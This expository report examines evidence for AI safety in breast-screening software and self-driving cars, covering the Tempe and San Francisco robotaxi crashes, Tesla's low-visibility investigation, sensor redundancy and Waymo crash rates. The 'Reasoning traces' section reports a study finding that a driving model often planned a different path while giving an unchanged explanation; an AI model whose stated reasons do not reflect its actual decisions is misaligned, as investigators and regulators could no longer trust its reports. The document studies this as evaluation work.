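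The objection about patients and scanners is now somewhat weaker for mammography, because PRAIM found higher detection with AI across age groups and breast densities, on machines from five manufacturers. The objection remains strong for chest X-rays. The experiments on hospital shortcuts showed that a good test result can be badly misleading, and a retrospective study of two hospitals can't rule that out.

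The Danish comparison supports the usual objection to more testing, that radiologists miss disease too. But radiologists also catch some of what software misses, such as the 11 cancers in AITIC, so a lower average miss rate for software doesn't settle whether a radiologist should still look at the images. The shortage of radiologists is a better argument for letting software report alone. If a patient would otherwise wait more than a month for a report, an imperfect result within minutes could be safer than an expert one that comes too late.

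The societies reasonably ask for supervised experience, but it can't provide all the evidence. In PRAIM, the radiologists who checked the scans could see the software's opinion, which may have influenced what they found. The NHS has begun a trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women, but a specialist will still look at every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial will test whether one reader can replace two for most scans. To find out whether clearly normal scans need a reader at all, a programme would have to leave them unread for a randomly chosen group of women, and then compare the interval cancers in that group with those in a group whose scans were still read.

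## Two robotaxi crashes and the explanations investigators needed: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

A serious car crash is noticed at once, whereas it may take years for anyone to notice that screening software wrongly cleared a mammogram. An automated car also records what its sensors detected and how its software responded. Investigators used such records to explain two crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. They could do so largely because both cars split driving into separate stages, which some newer designs don't do.

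Both cars carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software detected objects in the sensor data, tracked them over time and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else. It then predicted where each object would go and planned the car's path. Each stage passed on a result an engineer can read, such as "bicycle, in the left lane, moving with traffic".

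### Tempe: five wrong seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over when necessary, so this was a supervised test. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence from the car's log.

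| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
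| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions every time it changed her label. Without those positions it couldn't detect that she was moving sideways, so it predicted that she would stay still when it labelled her "other" and follow her lane when it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle. She was walking towards the car's lane throughout. The software never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

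The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the system could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it started to do 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

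The wrong predictions probably did more harm than the delay. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could still have stopped in time if the system had made a correct prediction at any point until a little over two seconds before. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. Braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed to perhaps 30–35 mph, which might have saved her life but would not have avoided the collision.

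### The operator and the brakes Uber switched off

Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. In terms of the formula for harmful misses, both the model and the human missed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

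The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

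After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software, which recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact.

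This replay is useful evidence that the repair addressed the fault, but Uber ran it, and its engineers knew which crash the software had to handle. The September version also contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much each one helped. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this shows little about how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

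### San Francisco: a car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco with nobody in the car. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and the other a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He warns that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that readers should assume both reports favour Cruise.

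| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the next one |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
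| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The Cruise car tracked the pedestrian correctly until a Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planning software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's own path. The Cruise car had also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

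Exponent's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. It calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. A car that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly, but the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, which should have been enough time for software that recognised the danger. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

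The Cruise car moved again after the collision because its software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. The software chose its response to a collision partly from where the car had been hit, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the pedestrian was too close and too low for the lidar to detect, apart from one raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for the car to pull over.

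The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rules allowed it to stay. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in its map, so the software classified the position as unacceptable and the car drove on. If either the software's estimate of the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

Cruise's collision software had the wrong position for the pedestrian. Better pedestrian recognition would not have solved this, because the software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Her lower legs remained visible to a side camera the whole time she was under the car, but the software didn't track them.

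The car's fallback was to pull over, which depended on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. The car finally stopped because a monitor comparing its wheel speeds detected that one wheel was slipping because of her body. The monitor could detect a problem without recognising a person. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. Remote staff had connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait for them after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic.

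### Who gets to see the recording

In Tempe, the investigators worked for a public body with no stake in Uber. Uber played back the sensor data for them, and they checked the recorded speeds against separate data from Volvo's control modules. In San Francisco, Exponent examined the crash frame by frame using software and data from Cruise.

Cruise's complete recording also did little good until officials had seen it properly. The company had a 45-second video from nine cameras by the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators that day. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which says it learned of the dragging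 from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead anyone, but it didn't interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. A regulator is in a poor position to judge the evidence or the investigation when the company chooses the video and hires the investigators.

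### One network from camera to steering

In both crashes, the intermediate results let investigators trace the failure to a particular stage. Uber's system detected the pedestrian but mispredicted her path. Cruise's tracker lost the pedestrian, and its collision software then used the wrong position. An engineer could find and change the faulty rule or map entry.

An end-to-end driving system replaces most or all of these stages with one network that turns camera images, and sometimes other sensor data, into a path or into steering and speed commands. If such a system had been driving in Tempe, the log might have contained the video, the car's planned path and millions of internal values with no agreed meaning. Investigators could have seen from the log that the car didn't plan to brake, but not whether the network had failed to detect the woman or had detected her and expected her to stop.

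Some end-to-end systems also output a list of detected objects, but the driving commands may not depend on that list. The network could display a pedestrian on the screen and still plan the car's path without using that detection.

Dividing driving software into stages can introduce faults between them. In Uber's software, a programmer's rule discarded useful information when one stage passed its results to the next. A single trained network has no such rule and might have learned to use the woman's movement however it classified her. Stages also leave some decisions unexplained. Cruise's prediction stage was itself a deep-learning model, so the log records which paths it predicted but not why. Separate stages help investigators narrow down where a fault lies, but that doesn't show that they drive more safely.

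### Reasoning traces

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and generate both a path and a short explanation. This explanation, called a reasoning trace, gives an action, its target and a reason, such as "slow down", "cyclist" and "cyclist is moving into the lane". An investigator would find this far easier to read than a network's internal values. But the model learned to produce such text from examples, and there is no guarantee that the stated reason determined the path.

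Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, provide some evidence from one of NVIDIA's driving models. They tested it on 1,996 real driving clips and on versions altered with changes such as fog, blur or extra brightness. In the quarter of altered cases where the planned path changed most, at least one part of the model's explanation changed in 48.4%. In the other 51.6%, the model planned a clearly different path but gave the same explanation.

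This makes the trace a partial warning signal at best, but it doesn't prove that the unchanged traces were false, because "slow down for the red light" can be true of two different paths. A changed trace may also not show the real cause. More direct tests would be to remove the cyclist from the images and check whether the path changes, or to alter the text while the model is running and check whether the path changes to match. These tests would resemble the marker swaps that exposed the COVID-19 classifiers.

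### Nineteen criteria for evidence

*Output Type Before Quality* aims mainly to work out what kind of explanation safety standards call for. Priyadershi and colleagues drew on four publications: AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning; ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics; ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as in both crashes; and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. They used these to derive 19 criteria for seven stages of a system's life, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents.

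They then scored six kinds of explanation against every criterion. A method gets 2 points if its type of output can satisfy the criterion, 1 if it can do so partly and 0 if it can't. For each stage, they compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

gap = (best causal score − best other score) ÷ (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. An explanation must contain a directed chain from cause to effect, give the size of the effect, account for other factors that could explain it, and list the conditions that trigger the hazard. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of arrows between variables with an equation for each, can meet all four criteria and scores 8. Counterfactual explanation, the next best method, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3) ÷ 8, or 62.5%.

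Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary where the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also meet that threshold, with gaps of 50% each. At the other four stages, including runtime monitoring, non-causal methods did at least as well as causal ones.

SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's output, divides that output among the input features according to how much each contributes, and returns the features as a ranked list. For Tempe, such a list might have put the woman's label first, her position second and the darkness third. Investigators needed to know how each step led to the next, which even a better ranking wouldn't show. When the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane and therefore didn't brake.

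A ranking can also reflect association rather than causation. If most foggy clips come from motorways, fog may seem to cause effects that are really due to high speed. Testing whether fog is the cause means adding it to the same clip and changing nothing else. Statisticians write the probability of outcome Y when X is set to x as P(Y | do(X = x)), to distinguish it from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y when X happens to be x.

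### How far the criteria can be trusted

The scores depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. Where a standard requires causes and effects, they took it to mean causation in the strict statistical sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. If a criterion requires a directed chain, a method that produces one passes almost by definition. Changing any single score by one step would not alter the three verdicts, but a different reading of "cause" would change many scores at once. The researchers also did the scoring themselves and leave scoring by independent raters to future work.

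A method can pass these criteria and still give a wrong answer, because the score depends only on the type of output. In the researchers' own experiment, they fitted a causal graph to the results from the altered clips, and it linked only three of the seven kinds of alteration (brightness, darkness and image noise) to changes in the car's path. It linked fog only when they relaxed the statistical threshold, and it never linked motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. Yet a direct comparison of altered with unaltered clips found an effect for all seven. When the researchers tried to identify the cause of a failure from its later effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common cause (30.8%).

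They altered the clips themselves, so the plain comparison is good causal evidence that rain, for example, changed the path, although it doesn't show how. They undersell the comparison when they describe it as a useful screening tool that doesn't supply the causal chain.

The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and tested only three of the six methods. All the researchers work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the model and the data. That doesn't invalidate the criteria, which anyone can check against the standards, but a supplier shouldn't alone decide what evidence its industry must give regulators.

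### What logs and replay can settle

The Tempe investigators had no causal graph or SHAP ranking, yet they met something close to the study's four criteria for incident investigation.

| Criterion | Answer in Tempe | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the fault | Path prediction, then the braking rules | Logged results of each stage |
| Separate the root cause from symptoms | Discarded positions led to the wrong paths | Uber's account of its design |
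| Say whether the trigger was known | A person crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design didn't allow for | Uber's account of its design |
| Support a revised safety case | Changed software braked much earlier | Uber's replay |

The log from the Tempe crash records that Uber's car delayed braking for a second, but only Uber could explain that it had accepted the delay to avoid false alarms. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations of a model have to lead back to the people who made decisions during its development. A court deciding who is liable may need Uber's reason for the delay more than an account of the network.

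A regulator approving a system needs to know how it will behave in general, before any crash has happened. McDermid and colleagues warn that explanation methods are often approximations, and that presenting them as more rigorous than they are creates unjustified trust. A regulator who accepted a fluent reasoning trace as proof of the cause would be trusting it more than is justified.

For a system with separate stages, a regulator can reasonably ask for good logs, the design documents and independent access to replay. For an end-to-end system, the company would also have to keep the raw sensor data and the exact software version, and let outside investigators run the network on altered recordings. They could brighten the scene, remove the bicycle or move the woman into a crosswalk, and see which change makes the car brake. This would let them test what caused the car's behavior without relying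 on the network's own explanation. But once the car brakes earlier in a replay than it did on the road, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured, and investigators have to continue in simulation.

Even a clear explanation would be harder to act on than it was in Tempe, where Uber could change the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions. The developer of an end-to-end network would usually have to retrain it and then check that the new version hadn't become worse at something else.

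## Cameras in glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

In Tempe and San Francisco, the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software mishandled the information. A fatal Tesla crash in November 2023 raised a different question: whether a car can detect that its cameras no longer show the road properly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating this in October 2024.

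NHTSA is investigating the versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) sold as "Beta" and "Supervised", not the driverless taxis that Tesla now runs in Texas and Florida. These versions are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. The findings still matter for unsupervised use, because a driverless car has no driver to notice when the cameras fail.

### Nine crashes and late warnings

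NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this as often the last stage before a recall, though NHTSA can close the case without finding a defect.

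Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road and everything on it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on this software. It reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

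Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA has concerns about the updated software too, and in March it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes don't show how often the monitor fails, because there is no crash to report when it gives a timely warning and the driver takes over. Some failures are probably missing too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were either fully redacted or requests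 for redaction.

In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the missing figures. It wants the monitor's counts of correct and false warnings and of correct and missed detections, the threshold for a warning, and the distances at which FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks what Tesla has changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, which involves the same trade-off as the operating point in mammography.

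A warning also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. The letter also quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claiming that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to take over in fog.

### How the image deteriorates

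Each pixel in a camera sensor collects light for a fraction of a second and records how much arrived, up to a maximum. When a low sun shines into the lens, the pixels around the sun's image reach that maximum and record plain white, so an object in that part of the view doesn't show up. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the glass, which lightens the rest of the image and reduces its contrast. A grey car may then differ too little from the grey road for the software to detect it.

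Fog weakens contrast with distance. Its droplets scatter light from the car ahead away from the camera and scatter daylight into it. A standard model gives the brightness I that the camera records:

I = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast. At 60 mph, the car carrying the camera covers those 50 metres in less than two seconds.

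Airborne dust has a similar effect, but it is often patchy, so a car can pass from clear air into a dense cloud almost at once. Dust may also stick to the lens.

Darkness, by contrast, makes images grainy. A pixel that receives N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, which is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image, because at 60 mph the car moves nearly a metre in a thirtieth of a second. NHTSA leaves ordinary darkness and rain out of its definition of reduced visibility because headlights and wipers can deal with them.

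Software can recover some of the detail that fog and glare obscure. Stretching the contrast of a foggy image makes a faint car easier to detect, although it also amplifies the noise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the inquiry, reports that Tesla announced in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare. The phrase seems to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw readings rather than a processed picture. That could preserve faint differences that ordinary processing discards, but it can't restore detail where glare has pushed pixels to their maximum value.

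Detecting the deterioration is difficult because a foggy image in which a lorry has disappeared can look much like an image of an empty foggy road. The object detector finds no vehicle in either. IDx-DR also checks its images, but its operator can retake a bad photograph while the patient waits. FSD's fallback is the driver, who may need 2 to 3 seconds to react. At 60 mph the car travels 55 to 80 metres in that time, so a warning just before impact comes too late. Fog and glare at least have known causes. It is harder to build a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs of every kind, which engineers want for aircraft.

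### What radar and lidar add

Radar sends out radio waves and measures how long the echo takes to return. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog and dust with little loss. Radar also measures an object's speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency.

Radar's picture is coarse, however. Bridges, road signs and metal covers in the road all return strong echoes, so many driver-assistance systems give little weight to stationary objects and can therefore ignore a stopped car. Echoes that bounce off several surfaces can make an object appear where there is none. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* also says that radar can misinterpret objects and must be carefully combined with other sensors.

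Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well in the dark. But that light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, and fog droplets scatter it much as they scatter visible light. The pulse also crosses the fog twice. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the echo from a car 50 metres away has about 5% of its clear-air strength. Light reflected by the fog itself can also create false echoes.

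| Condition | Cameras | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Lose part of the view and contrast elsewhere | Unaffected | Works, with more noise |
| Fog or dust | Lose contrast with distance | Little affected | Loses range and records false echoes |
| Darkness | Grainy or blurred beyond the headlights | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Traffic lights and written signs | Can read them | Can't read them | Can't read them |

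### The dispute over cameras alone

Supporters of camera-only driving point out that people drive by sight, on roads built for people. Every self-driving car needs cameras to read traffic lights and signs. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them in millions of cars and collect examples of rare events that a small fleet of expensive cars might never encounter.

Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe because their readings can conflict. If radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to decide which reading to act on. Suppose each sensor gives one false alarm per 1,000 miles. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle would brake unnecessarily about twice per 1,000 miles, which could cause rear-end collisions. Uber delayed its car's braking because it feared false alarms. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco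 both carried cameras, radar and lidar, but these didn't protect the pedestrians from faults in the software.

On this view, a camera-only car should handle fog as a careful driver does, by slowing down until it can stop within the distance it can see. This works if the car can tell how far it can see, but the crashes NHTSA examined are evidence that FSD couldn't always tell.

The best argument for a second sensor is that it can check the first. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras don't, the mismatch is evidence that something is wrong, and the car can slow down even if it can't tell which sensor is right. A camera-only monitor has to judge the quality of the images from the images themselves.

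Radar seems to me the wrong thing for a company to save money on if nobody is driving, but NHTSA hasn't shown that it would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla gave the agency an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has asked for everything related to it. Playtech rightly cautions that the document's contents aren't public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow case.

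### When two sensors fail together

The value of a second sensor depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the first. If two sensors each miss one object in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same object one time in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause that makes both miss the same object. With p as the miss rate of each sensor and s as the shared fraction:

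P(both miss) ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the second is 0.0009², or 0.00000081. Their sum is about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times the figure for independent failures.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss the object |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Nearly all of the risk in the 10% case comes from the shared cause. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause alone would still produce one joint miss in 10,000.

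Weather can produce this result even if the sensors have no parts in common. For example, two sensors might miss nothing in clear air but each miss one object in 10 in thick fog. If 1% of objects appear in thick fog and the rest in clear air, each sensor misses one object in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both sensors miss one foggy object in 100, which is one object in 10,000 overall. A company that multiplied the two average miss rates would get one in a million, underestimating the risk a hundredfold.

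Cameras and radar are therefore a better pair for fog than cameras and lidar. Software can also be a common cause of failure. If one network combines the data from both sensors and has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry, it may miss one even when both sensors provide good data.

### Measuring robustness with damaged images

Researchers measure robustness to natural degradation by damaging test images in controlled ways. They usually follow ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and snow, to the ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. Networks being tested are not supposed to train on these corruptions.

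For each corruption c, the benchmark adds up a network's error rates E over the five severities and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet:

corruption error = Σ E(network, c, severity) ÷ Σ E(AlexNet, c, severity)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored about 77%, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. But it also made far fewer errors on clean ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the increase in errors caused by corruption, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, so its higher accuracy had not made it less sensitive to corruption.

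Driving benchmarks apply the same idea to systems that locate objects in three dimensions. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong and colleagues simulated bad weather in both camera images and lidar data. The table gives rounded results for two well-known detectors. It uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when a detector finds most objects with few false detections.

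| Simulated condition | Cameras only (BEVFormer) | Cameras and lidar (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 68 |
| Snow | 6 | 63 |
| Rain | 25 | 66 |
| Fog | 33 | 54 |
| Strong sunlight | 42 | 64 |

The detector with lidar was better throughout. Snow almost disabled the camera-only detector but barely affected the one with lidar. In fog, both lost about a fifth of their score, which is consistent with fog scattering the light that both sensors use. The sunlight result is hard to reconcile with real crashes in glare. A simulated patch of sun may leave the car ahead visible, but real glare can saturate the pixels that would have shown it.

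*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested 33 models and found that those that scored better on clean images tended to do better on damaged ones. Using a longer sequence of frames also helped, probably because a car hidden in one frame may be visible in an earlier one. In models that combine cameras and lidar, removing the lidar hurt performance far more than removing the cameras, so such a model can't necessarily rely on its cameras if the lidar fails.

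### From a benchmark score to a crash rate

None of these scores can be converted directly into crashes per mile. A crash rate depends on several quantities, added up over all driving conditions:

crashes per mile = Σ (share of miles in the condition × hazards per mile × P(system misses the hazard for too long) × P(nothing else prevents the crash))

A benchmark provides only indirect evidence about the third of these, and none about the others. It usually counts a missed parked car on the far side of the road as heavily as a missed pedestrian in front. It also tends to score each moment separately, so a detector that loses cars for a tenth of a second at a time, which may be harmless, could have the same average score as one that loses a car for three seconds, which may cause a collision.

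In an invented example, a car drives 1% of its miles in fog, meets one dangerous obstacle per 1,000 foggy miles, and fails to detect one in 100 of these obstacles in time. A driver prevents half of the resulting crashes, which leaves one crash in fog per 20 million total miles. Without the driver, the car would crash in fog twice as often, even with the same detector and the same benchmark score. If the operator reliably kept the car off the road in fog, there would be no such crashes.

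### What Tesla's driverless record covers

Tesla began carrying passengers in supervised robotaxis in June 2025, and its published driverless record starts on 22 January 2026. According to Land Line, the company announced in 2025 that it would use FSD for the service. The driverless service is therefore related to supervised FSD, but it may use a different software version, and it has remote staff and a limited service area. NHTSA's findings about supervised FSD give regulators a good reason to ask for evidence that Tesla has fixed the fault, though they don't prove that the driverless service has it.

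The size of Tesla's Robotaxi fleet is uncertain. NHTSA estimates it at 1,000 vehicles in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opens a review of a petition about speeding. In *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, Lambert (2026) suspects that this figure comes from Texas registrations and includes cars not yet in service. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that a crowd-sourced tracker had counted more than 1,300 vehicles by early December. Tesla didn't say whether the 10 million miles include supervised driving. Lambert also mentions a separate federal inquiry into how Tesla certified the Cybercab, its two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals.

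Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) cites Tesla's safety report, which gives 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, about 95% of them in Texas, and no injuries caused. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 collisions with injuries over the same distance. However, Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out a case in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. The comparison depends heavily on whether the human estimate follows the same rule.

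Other counts look worse because they include minor contacts. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on about 800,000 paid miles up to February, most of them supervised. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) reports that Electrek later found 43 robotaxi reports in NHTSA's database, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. Those reports also cover rides with a safety monitor aboard, so dividing 3.1 million miles by 43 wouldn't give a driverless crash rate.

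The same article describes eight Cybercab crashes. Four happened with test drivers using the supervised system, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four as confidential, so the public can't tell whether poor visibility played a part. Remote operation further complicates the record. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) reports that five robotaxi collisions followed a remote takeover, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take control.

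The mileage provides the least evidence about the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. Tesla Mag gives 862,000 miles at night and 113,000 in rain, but no figure for glare, fog or dust. If 1% of the total miles were driven in those conditions, Tesla's estimate implies that human drivers would have had about 0.09 injury collisions over the same distance. Robotaxis ten times as dangerous would have had about 0.9, so zero collisions would be unsurprising in either case. Waymo's much longer record makes it easier to work out how many miles such comparisons need, but Tesla could already publish its miles in poor visibility and how often its cars slowed, stopped or called for help during them.

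## Waymo's driverless miles and how much they prove

By June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost 90 times Tesla's driverless total. Its cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. The record is long enough to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are rare even over this distance. Nobody could tell from the record that some of the cars were driving past stopped school buses.

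### Injury crashes per mile

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figures include crashes on surface streets up to June 2026, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
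| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

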